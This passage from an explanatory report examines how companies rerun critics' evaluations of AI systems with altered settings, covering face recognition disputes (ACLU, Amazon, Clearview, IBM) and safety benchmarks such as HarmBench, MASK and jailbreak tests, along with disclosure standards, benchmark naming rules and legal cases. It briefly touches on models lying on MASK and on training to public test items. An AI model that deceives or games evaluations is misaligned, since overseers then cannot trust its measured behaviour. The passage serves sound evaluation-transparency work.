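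| 6. Uncertainty | The number of independent cases, a 95% range and the judge's measured error rates | A clean result from a test too small to find rare failures |
| 7. Evaluators | Who chose the evaluators, who paid them and who could block publication | A panel with ties to the company |
| 8. Data | Which cases, responses and scores outsiders can inspect, and how | Miscounted or misjudged results |

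The settings entry should follow a fixed list and include the settings that stayed the same. Clearview's panel chose what to mention, and it gave the size of the gallery but didn't point out that the legislators were in it. The list should include the number of mated and non-mated searches for a face search, and the source of the attack for a jailbreak test. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish direct attacks, which the tester builds using the target system, from transfer attacks, which the tester builds on another model and carries over. A rerun could switch from one to the other without changing the attack's name.

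IBM's form could have been very short. It would have stated that the auditors counted every answer while IBM counted only those above 99% confidence. It would also have included the number of photos this removed from each group and the error rate with every answer counted. Readers could then have seen most of the problem without waiting for a second audit.

The list of runs is the hardest entry to check, and it can matter a great deal. A system that fails on 1% of requests has a 13% chance of getting through 200 independent requests without a failure. If the company makes ten such runs with fresh requests each time, the chance that at least one is clean rises to 76%:

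1 − (1 − 0.99^200)^10 ≈ 0.76

A company could leave the other nine runs off the form, but it would then be making a false statement that an employee or an auditor with access to the test logs could contradict, which is riskier than saying nothing.

The tester already has the facts needed for most of the other entries. Running the test under the original settings may take extra work, but it is often cheap. The ACLU's whole test cost $12.33, and Cisco's cost less than $50. Sometimes that run is impossible, for example because two companies score faces on different scales, and the tester can explain this in one sentence on the form.

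### How the documented cases score

The table scores only what each tester published with its result, not facts that reporters or rivals uncovered later. The ACLU's test wasn't a rerun, so two columns don't apply to it.

| Test | Settings | Reasons | Exclusions | Runs | Original settings | Uncertainty | Evaluators | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACLU, 2018 | Partly | – | No | No | – | No | Yes | No |
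| Amazon's first rerun, 2018 | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| IBM's answer to Gender Shades, 2018 | Partly | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Clearview's panel, 2019 | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | No | No |
| Comparitech, 2020 | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| Google's Project Naptime, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
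| DeepSeek on HarmBench, 2025 | Partly | Yes | No | No | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| xAI's MASK score for Grok 4.20, 2026 | No | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| xAI's MASK score for Grok 4.5, 2026 | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | Yes | No |

Clearview's panel left most of the form blank, but it disclosed enough for critics to find the main flaw. Lippman and colleagues gave the size of both galleries and both thresholds, so anyone could see that they had replaced the ACLU's arrest photos with Clearview's entire database. The report doesn't state who chose the three panelists or whether anyone paid them, although its cover describes the test as "Conducted Independently By" them and it ends with their biographies.

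A company that tests its own product can easily get a "Yes" in the evaluator column, so that answer deserves little credit. xAI's score for Grok 4.20 has no "Yes" in any other column. xAI disclosed somewhat more about its next MASK score, giving the new grading rule in a footnote.

Google was the only company that reported results under the original settings. It also had less at stake, since it was criticizing Meta's benchmark rather than defending a product that had failed. Disclosure also helps readers catch errors. Comparitech published the number of false matches and the number of politicians in its rerun, so readers could work out that its rate of 13% should have been 6%.

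A poor score on the form doesn't make a result wrong. Amazon disclosed little in 2018, but Comparitech's later test still supported Amazon's main point about the threshold. xAI's 27% could also be an accurate result from a fair test, but readers can't tell whether it is.

### Critics owe disclosure too

Amazon complained that the ACLU had refused to release its data. The complaint was partly fair. Without the photos, Amazon couldn't repeat the test exactly, and outsiders couldn't find out whether people of color were overrepresented in the gallery. The ACLU could reply that its method was no secret, since Amazon and the Washington County sheriff's office had published instructions in 2017 for searching arrest photos in the same way.

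The ACLU may have had a reason to withhold the arrest photos, since some of the people in them may never have been convicted. But it could still have published the photos of the members of Congress, a racial breakdown of the gallery and the similarity scores of the 28 false matches. The scores would have been especially useful because, if all 28 were below 99%, they would have shown without a rerun that Amazon's argument about the threshold was right for the ACLU's own data.

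The Gender Shades auditors hadn't shared their images with companies either, so IBM had to assemble its own set, and nobody can tell how much of its low error rate came from easier photos. But the auditors' paper described the benchmark in enough detail for others to rebuild it, and they sent the results to the three companies on December 19, 2017, seven weeks before the findings became public. They borrowed this procedure from security research, where people who find a flaw give the company time to respond before announcing it.

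Keeping the images private helped by making it harder for companies to train on them. IBM's error rate for darker-skinned women fell by half on images that the auditors had never given it, so the improvement is unlikely to have come from memorizing the test. But the portraits came from parliamentary websites, so IBM could have collected many of them itself.

But keeping test items secret also hides critics' mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues found a request for dating app tips among 160 "harmful" requests because they could read the requests. Because Apple had described its puzzles, Lawsen could show that some of them had no solution. If those test items had been secret, the errors would probably still be in the scores.

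The best compromise is usually to publish some of the test questions and keep the rest private. MASK has 1,000 public questions and 500 private ones, which lets others inspect the test and makes it possible to detect training on the public questions. If a model tends to lie on about 43% of the questions in both sets, chance will rarely make its two scores differ by more than about five percentage points. If the sets are equally hard, a model that beats its private score by much more than that on the public questions has probably learned them.

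### Letting a third party hold the data

Critics and companies could also give the test items to someone both sides trust. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) suggests something similar for evaluations of whether AI models could help people make chemical or biological weapons. It allows a developer to leave dangerous details out of the public report if the developer gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and prints a statement from that body.

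NIST already works this way in face recognition, where developers submit software and never see the mugshots. In 2026 it extended the idea to other AI systems through its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation program. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) describes the program as a secure environment for testing models on blind datasets. *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* (PYMNTS) explains that the results should be more rigorous than those of public benchmarks because models won't have seen the data in advance. The program starts with models that analyze images in three fields, including quantum science, so it wouldn't yet settle a dispute about jailbreaks or honesty.

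A third party can make mistakes that nobody outside can see, and it may have interests of its own, as an American agency does when it tests a Chinese model. It also needs the vendor's cooperation, and Rekognition wasn't among the algorithms NIST tested in 2019. If the third party sends private questions through a company's online service, the company could in principle record them, so the questions may be safe to use only once. Still, a third party would have suited the ACLU and Amazon well. A university could have kept the photos, run Rekognition at both thresholds and published the counts.

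### What standards and laws require

Several standards and laws already cover parts of the form. In biometrics, the main one is ISO/IEC 19795, an international standard for testing and reporting performance. For AI models, McCaslin and colleagues developed a reporting standard called STREAM with advice from 23 experts. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces AI 800-2, a draft guide to language-model benchmarks that the agency released for comment in January 2026. Nine countries and the EU built on that draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a paper from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and US state laws add requirements for the largest developers.

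| Standard or law | Binding? | Must testers report departures from the original protocol? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 19795 | No, unless a contract or regulation adopts it | Not specifically for copies of another body's test, but it covers thresholds, excluded data and uncertainty |
| NIST's face recognition tests | No, developers choose whether to enter | Not needed, because NIST runs every test itself |
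| STREAM | No | Yes, with a justification |
| NIST AI 800-2 | No, a voluntary draft | Indirectly, by documenting settings |
| International Network's guide | No | Partly, for changes made while refining a test |
| EU code's model reports | Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is law | Not specifically |
| California and New York frontier-AI laws | Yes, for large developers | Not specifically |

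STREAM comes closest to the form. To get full credit, a developer that changes the scoring or testing method an outside designer recommends must acknowledge the difference and briefly justify it. If it uses only some of the questions, it must give the original number and explain how it chose the subset. Other criteria cover the number of runs, uncertainty and results under alternative conditions. But the first version applies only to chemical and biological benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues warn that it isn't sufficient for red teaming, so a company could follow STREAM fully and still change a jailbreak test without disclosing it. STREAM also grades only the reporting, so a badly designed test can get full marks if the developer describes it well.

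The best wording is in the International Network's guide, which says that evaluators who refine a test over several rounds should record what they changed, why, and how this affected the results. It also says that graders and scoring rules should always stay the same in a comparison, while prompts may vary if the aim is to find out the most a model can do. By that principle, Google could legitimately give models better tools, but xAI's new grading rule meant its MASK scores from before and after the change couldn't be compared. However, the guide doesn't cover red teaming, agents or tests of how models tend to behave, so it excludes HarmBench, AgentDojo and MASK.

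*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton, explains that the draft recommends evaluators document their settings, quantify uncertainty, consider publishing results for each question and qualify their claims. The draft also treats releasing transcripts, the full records of what a model did, as an emerging practice. The researchers wanted NIST to go further and require several runs of each task, because the same agent often succeeds on one run and fails on the next under identical conditions. Repeated runs would help with the form's entry on uncertainty, and transcripts would help with the entry on data.

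According to the Network's guide, the EU code requires evaluations to measure what they claim to measure (internal validity), produce results that hold outside the test (external validity), and let others get the same results (reproducibility). A developer would find it hard to meet the reproducibility requirement without recording its settings. But it sends its full model report to the EU's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary, so outside critics may never learn which settings changed.

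California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. This covers little on the form beyond the evaluator entry. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. A developer could probably comply with both laws without disclosing that it had replaced a judge or dropped some questions, and neither law covers an ordinary face search by police.

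### How completely companies report

Audits of published evaluations suggest that voluntary standards haven't yet had much effect. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and checked whether each included the minimum information needed to repeat the test. For most benchmarks this was only two settings, temperature and maximum output length. At least one required setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric.

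Across 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them on average. These figures may somewhat understate disclosure, because Reuel and colleagues relied on shared databases and leaderboards, which can omit a setting that the developer published elsewhere.

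They also found that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs, so readers usually have nothing to compare a company's number with. When several organizations reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Some of those differences may be due to chance, which the threshold doesn't account for. For safety benchmarks, only 0.8% of results came from the developer alone, compared with 15.1% for benchmarks that test agents.

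*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares three reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, which came out later that year. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and were among the most detailed at the time. Of the 23 applicable STREAM criteria, 16 were met fully or in part by at least one report, and the other seven were met by none. No report gave an example question, a full account of how the testers prompted the model, or a specific result that would have proved the company's conclusion wrong.

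One of their examples shows how much the answer format can matter. OpenAI tested o3 on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures whether a model can solve problems in laboratory work with viruses. On a version with a single correct answer per question, o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1, which looks reassuring to anyone worried about models helping to make biological weapons. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran both models on a harder version that required them to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%.

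OpenAI couldn't have reported this as a departure, because SecureBio published its recommended method only after o3's report came out. The question sets also differed slightly. But OpenAI had stated which answer format it used, which let Reed and colleagues suggest that the models tied because the easier version was no longer hard enough to show a difference between them. OpenAI also explained clearly when it changed another benchmark, ProtocolQA, from multiple choice to open-ended questions, so companies can already disclose such changes well when they choose to.

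### The outside auditors due by December 31

Outside auditors may soon check the reports of six companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed an accord with President Trump on September 29, 2026. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On December 3 the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and standards for controls and board reviews are to follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The accord is nonbinding (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*), and companies face no penalty for missing the December deadline (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

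"Monitor model safety" is broad enough that it could include checking how a company reran a critic's test, but none of the published terms mention evaluation reports or changes to test protocols. The companies could still add such checks to the January standards. An auditor would be particularly useful for checking the list of runs, because it could compare the list with the company's internal logs.

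Each company hires its own auditor, though, and an auditor that depends on the company for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. The evaluator entry on the form would therefore matter as much here as it did for Clearview's panel. The accord also doesn't apply to Amazon, Clearview, DeepSeek or IBM, so readers of their results will still have to rely on what those companies choose to publish.

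## Check whether the test's name may be used, and what the law says about the claim

Few buyers read a full test report, however much it discloses. Most see one line of marketing, and in that line Clearview said it had used the ACLU's method to score 100%. A police department that knew Amazon's software had failed the ACLU's test would naturally conclude that Clearview's had passed it.

### The dispute over the ACLU's name

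Haskins and Mac found the panel's report in Clearview's pitch to the police in North Miami, Florida. In January 2020, after the first news stories about the company, Clearview made the same claim publicly in a new section of its website called "Clearview Facts", stating that independent experts had rated it 100% accurate under the ACLU's "facial recognition accuracy methodology".

The ACLU had counted false matches and never measured how often Rekognition finds the right person, so it had no such methodology. The panel had been a little more careful, claiming only to use "the same basic methodology".

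After the ACLU complained, Clearview took the group's name off its website on January 28 but kept a statement that an independent panel of experts had "reviewed and certified" its accuracy and reliability. Ton-That defended the original claim, telling Haskins and Mac that Clearview had used the ACLU's test because it appreciated the group's efforts to highlight demographic bias.

The ACLU also objected that Clearview had given the impression that the ACLU might endorse its product. The ACLU opposes this kind of surveillance even when the software is accurate, so it wouldn't have endorsed the product even if Clearview had replicated the test exactly and gotten a perfect score.

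Removing the ACLU's name from the website ended the suggestion of an endorsement there, but it also made the claim harder to check. Readers no longer had a named test to look up, so they were less likely to notice that Clearview had searched a different database from the ACLU's. The name also stayed in the panel's report, which Clearview kept using.

### How benchmark organizations control their names

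The ACLU could do little except complain, because it had published a result, not a named benchmark with terms of use. Computer makers have long advertised benchmark scores, and the organizations that run those benchmarks have detailed rules for using the benchmarks' names.

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) publishes computer performance benchmarks, and the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) publishes database benchmarks. SPEC last updated its rules in May 2026, and TPC includes its rules in a longer set of policies. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* covers MLPerf, which measures the speed of AI hardware and software. Its *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* covers AILuminate, a safety benchmark with more than 24,000 test prompts per language.

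| Benchmark | Results that may use the name without a warning | What other results need | Possible consequences of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPEC | Those that follow all of the benchmark's rules | A clear label such as "(nc)" for non-compliant, or "est." where SPEC allows estimates | Penalties that SPEC decides case by case |
| TPC | Those that an auditor or review board has certified | "Derived from" before the name, a list of all deviations and a statement that the results aren't comparable | A letter, a press release, a fine of up to $10,000 or expulsion |
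| MLPerf | Those that MLCommons has reviewed | "Unverified" next to each score | Removal within three business days, a public statement or a ban on future submissions |
| AILuminate | Official results that MLCommons has published | Nobody may publish them | None listed |

Under TPC's rules, Clearview's claim would have needed a label roughly like this:

> This test was adapted from the ACLU's 2018 test of members of Congress. Clearview searched its own database, which contained photos of the legislators, so this result is not comparable to the ACLU's.

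A label like this is short enough for a website, and few police departments would have been impressed by it.

TPC prohibits comparing official results with results from a modified test (TPC, 2019). If MASK had the same rule, xAI could not have printed 27% for Grok 4.20 next to 43% for Grok 4 unless both scores came from the modified questions.

xAI called its next version "MASK-Rectified", which was more honest than "MASK" but would probably still break SPEC's rules. In SPEC's example, a group that combines parts of two SPEC benchmarks into a new score may call it "GamePerfMark" but not "SPECgame", which sounds like something SPEC created. "MASK-Rectified" likewise sounds like an official correction, but it was one company's view of what MASK had gotten wrong.

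A changed test can succeed under a different name. HammerDB, a program for testing databases, includes a simplified version of TPC-C, a TPC benchmark. HammerDB's *What is the TPC and the TPROC-C workload derived from TPC-C?* explains that the changes make the test easier and cheaper to run. HammerDB calls its version TPROC-C, so readers can tell which test produced a score.

MLPerf handles changes with two divisions. Everyone in the closed division uses the same reference model, while companies in the open division may use others (MLCommons, 2021). Anyone who compares results from the two divisions must identify every reason the open result would not have qualified as a closed one. This is a good rule because readers can't tell from the label "open" alone whether the tester changed one small thing or nearly everything.

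AMD's *Accelerating Generative AI* shows why the list of differences is useful. AMD entered some 2025 results in the open division but wrote that they met all the requirements for the closed one. If so, the list would be empty, and a reader would want to know why AMD hadn't entered the results in the closed division.

SPEC also allows testers to compare an old benchmark with its replacement only if they run some systems on both versions and use those results to convert the scores, which is close to a bridge run. Testers must also make clear that the comparison is approximate, because different systems can give different conversion rates. A company that modifies a safety test should therefore rerun several older models on it.

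DeepSeek replaced HarmBench's judge and still called the result a HarmBench score. xAI modified MASK and left the jailbreak results out of its AgentHarm scores. No rules like these stopped either company. Researchers could publish naming rules with the tests they design, which would take almost no effort, though enforcing the rules would be harder.

### Who checks, and who can be punished

TPC lists a result only after an auditor or review board has certified it. Auditors must know the benchmark well and have no conflicts of interest, and TPC can make candidates take a written exam with a pass mark of 85%. Clearview's panelists would have had trouble qualifying, because none appeared to have experience with face recognition, and a Clearview founder had recruited one of them.

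Other members can then challenge the result, and the company can't avoid the review by withdrawing the result. If TPC finds an insignificant deviation, the company has 30 days to explain which rule it broke and quantify the effect on the result. The second requirement is the most useful here, because readers mainly need to know how much a change moved the score. None of the reruns by Amazon, IBM, Clearview or xAI included that figure.

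MLPerf also relies partly on competitors to review results. According to MLCommons, the committee that oversees the reviews includes a representative of each company that submitted results. Competitors have a strong reason to look for mistakes and usually know where to look, but they may be less eager to object to a practice they all share.

These penalties mostly affect companies that want to take part. TPC can fine a member between $500 and $2,000 for a major violation, or up to $10,000 if the member has committed another in the past four years. With non-members, it can only request compliance, correct them publicly, or defend its trademarks. A ban on future MLPerf submissions likewise has little effect on a company that never planned to submit.

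Even for members, a $10,000 fine is trivial compared with a large sale. The press release probably hurts more, since customers and competitors can read it.

### The FTC's case against IntelliVision

Even if nobody controls a test's name, consumer-protection law may still apply to the claim. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive customers. In December 2024 it accused IntelliVision, which sells face recognition software, of making claims about the accuracy and bias of its software without the evidence to support them.

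The FTC alleged that IntelliVision had claimed one of the highest accuracy rates on the market and "zero gender or racial bias". The company had also claimed to have trained its software on millions of faces. Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* reports that it had used images of about 100,000 people, and that NIST's test results undermined its other claims.

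IntelliVision settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The commissioners approved the final order 5–0 in January 2025. It bars IntelliVision from misrepresenting how accurate its software is or how well it works for people of different genders, ethnicities and skin tones. It also bars the company from making claims about accuracy or lack of bias unless it has, and relies on, "competent and reliable testing", the FTC announced. The order lasts 20 years, according to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies*. Violating it can bring a civil penalty of up to $51,744, according to Hunton's *FTC Issues Proposed Consent Order Against IntelliVision for False or Misleading Claims*.

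The order binds only IntelliVision, but the FTC's approach matters for anyone who reruns a test with changed settings. The agency didn't have to show that the software was inaccurate, because it could object that IntelliVision had made claims without support. This rightly makes the company responsible for supporting its own claims, since outsiders often can't run the test themselves.

A company that reruns a critic's test with changed settings has a test to cite, but whether that test is good enough should depend on the claim. The panel's test, for example, supports a statement about how often Clearview ranks a legislator's own photos first, but not a general claim of accuracy.

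Claims of zero bias are even harder to support. If a company tests 300 people in each group and finds no errors, the true error rate in any group could still be about 1%, by the 3/*n* rule. A careful company would therefore state the largest difference between groups that its test could have missed.

### Vermont's case against Clearview

Vermont challenged Clearview's "100%" claim itself in court, though its main complaint was about privacy. In a letter dated March 5, 2020, the Vermont Attorney General's Office (2020) warned Clearview that it could seek up to $10,000 for each violation, and that each photograph downloaded was a separate violation. The letter didn't mention accuracy, but the lawsuit Vermont filed five days later accused Clearview of deceiving the public about seven subjects, including accuracy.

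Vermont objected to two of Clearview's accuracy claims. It alleged that Clearview had advertised rates of 98.6% to 99.6% without providing evidence, and had claimed 100% accuracy under the ACLU's methodology before retracting that claim. Vermont added that Clearview hadn't submitted its algorithm to the only organization that publicly tests face recognition.

Clearview asked the court to dismiss the case. On September 4, 2020, Judge Helen Toor allowed the accuracy claims and most of the others to proceed. Vermont Superior Court's *Ruling on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* gives three requirements for deception under state law:

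1. A statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers.
2. The consumers interpret it reasonably under the circumstances.
3. It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they do or decide about the product.

Vermont didn't have to show that the claims had harmed anyone. Clearview argued that ordinary Vermonters weren't its customers, but Toor replied that on this theory the state couldn't act against a false advertisement until somebody had bought the product. She also ruled that the First Amendment doesn't protect deceptive advertising. She said tiny errors wouldn't count as material, such as a company claiming 95.3% accuracy when the true figure is 95.2%.

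Clearview submitted a sworn statement that it had tested its software on MegaFace. Toor couldn't consider it at that stage, because a court deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true. She therefore ruled only that the "100%" claim could be illegal if Vermont proved its allegations, and did not decide whether Clearview had deceived anyone.

Vermont never got the chance to prove these allegations in that case. Clearview had argued from the start that Chittenden County was the wrong place to sue, and a judge eventually agreed, as Attorney General Clark (2024) told state legislators. Vermont sued again in another county in April 2025. *Attorney General Clark Refiles Lawsuit Against Clearview AI* (Vermont Attorney General's Office, 2025) focuses on the collection and sale of face data and doesn't mention accuracy.

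MLex's *Clearview AI seeks to dismiss Vermont AG's scraping suit* (2025) reports that Clearview asked for that case to be dismissed too, this time arguing that it had no contacts with Vermont. Biometric Update's *Vermont judge weighs jurisdiction claims in lawsuit against Clearview AI* reports that the judge agreed Clearview wasn't doing business in the state in the normal sense but took time to consider the request. VTDigger later wrote that a judge had "also thrown out" the first suit, which implies that the second had failed too.

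So more than five years of litigation produced no decision on whether the claim was deceptive. The ACLU complained and got its name removed from Clearview's website within weeks of its appearing there. The law can impose much larger penalties than a critic can, but a reader who has to decide now whether to trust a claim can't wait for a legal decision.

### How a true "100%" can mislead

The panel may well have been correct in counting no wrong person among the top two results for any of 834 legislators. But "100% accurate" could still be an unfair description of the product, because the score leaves out searches for people who aren't in the database. Suppose 400 of every 1,000 police searches were for such people, and 160 of those returned a stranger. Even if the software found the right person in all of the other 600, 160 of the 760 searches that returned somebody, or 21%, would return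 a stranger.

Toor considered a similar problem in Clearview's privacy policy. The policy described a right to have personal data erased and said that the right varied by jurisdiction, but most Americans didn't have it. She wrote that the wording "might not be literally false" but that Clearview could have described the right less misleadingly. Her reasoning also fits the accuracy claim, although she didn't apply it there. Clearview could have written that its software found the right person in every search for a legislator whose photos it already had.

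Clearview would have a reasonable defense for the panel's report, which gave the size of the database and described the procedure. Police departments are professional buyers, and a court might expect them to read a short report before spending public money. The website is harder to defend, because it gave the score and the ACLU's name without describing the procedure. A buyer could reasonably conclude that Clearview rarely points to the wrong person, which is highly material to police.

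### When rules about names silence critics

Rules that stop a company from misusing a test can also stop a critic from using it. MLCommons prohibits publishing any unofficial AILuminate result. This prevents a developer from running the practice test twenty times and advertising the best score. But a researcher who runs the practice test and finds that a model does much worse than its official grade can't publish that either, so the public may miss a warning.

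SPEC's rules are better here. Researchers may publish results that break the benchmark's rules, including results from modified test software, as long as they clearly mark them as non-compliant. Tables, diagrams and abstracts must make this clear on their own, because people often copy them without the surrounding text. A safety benchmark could use the same rules to let critics publish while preventing companies from passing off a changed test as the original.

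Some software companies go further and forbid customers from publishing benchmark results at all. ITPro Today's *The Truth About the TPC* gives "fear of getting sued" as the short answer to a reader who wondered why TPC didn't test every database it could get. If Amazon had enforced such a ban against the ACLU, the public might never have learned about the 28 false matches.

Amazon Web Services has milder terms, which allow publishing a benchmark only if the publisher discloses enough for others to replicate it. Readers of a disputed test need roughly the same information. The ACLU's test would not have met this condition, because the ACLU kept its photos private.

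A condition like this is fair only if the vendor meets it too. Amazon would not have met it in its replies to the ACLU in 2018 or to the Gender Shades follow-up in 2019, because it didn't publish the photos it used for either reply.
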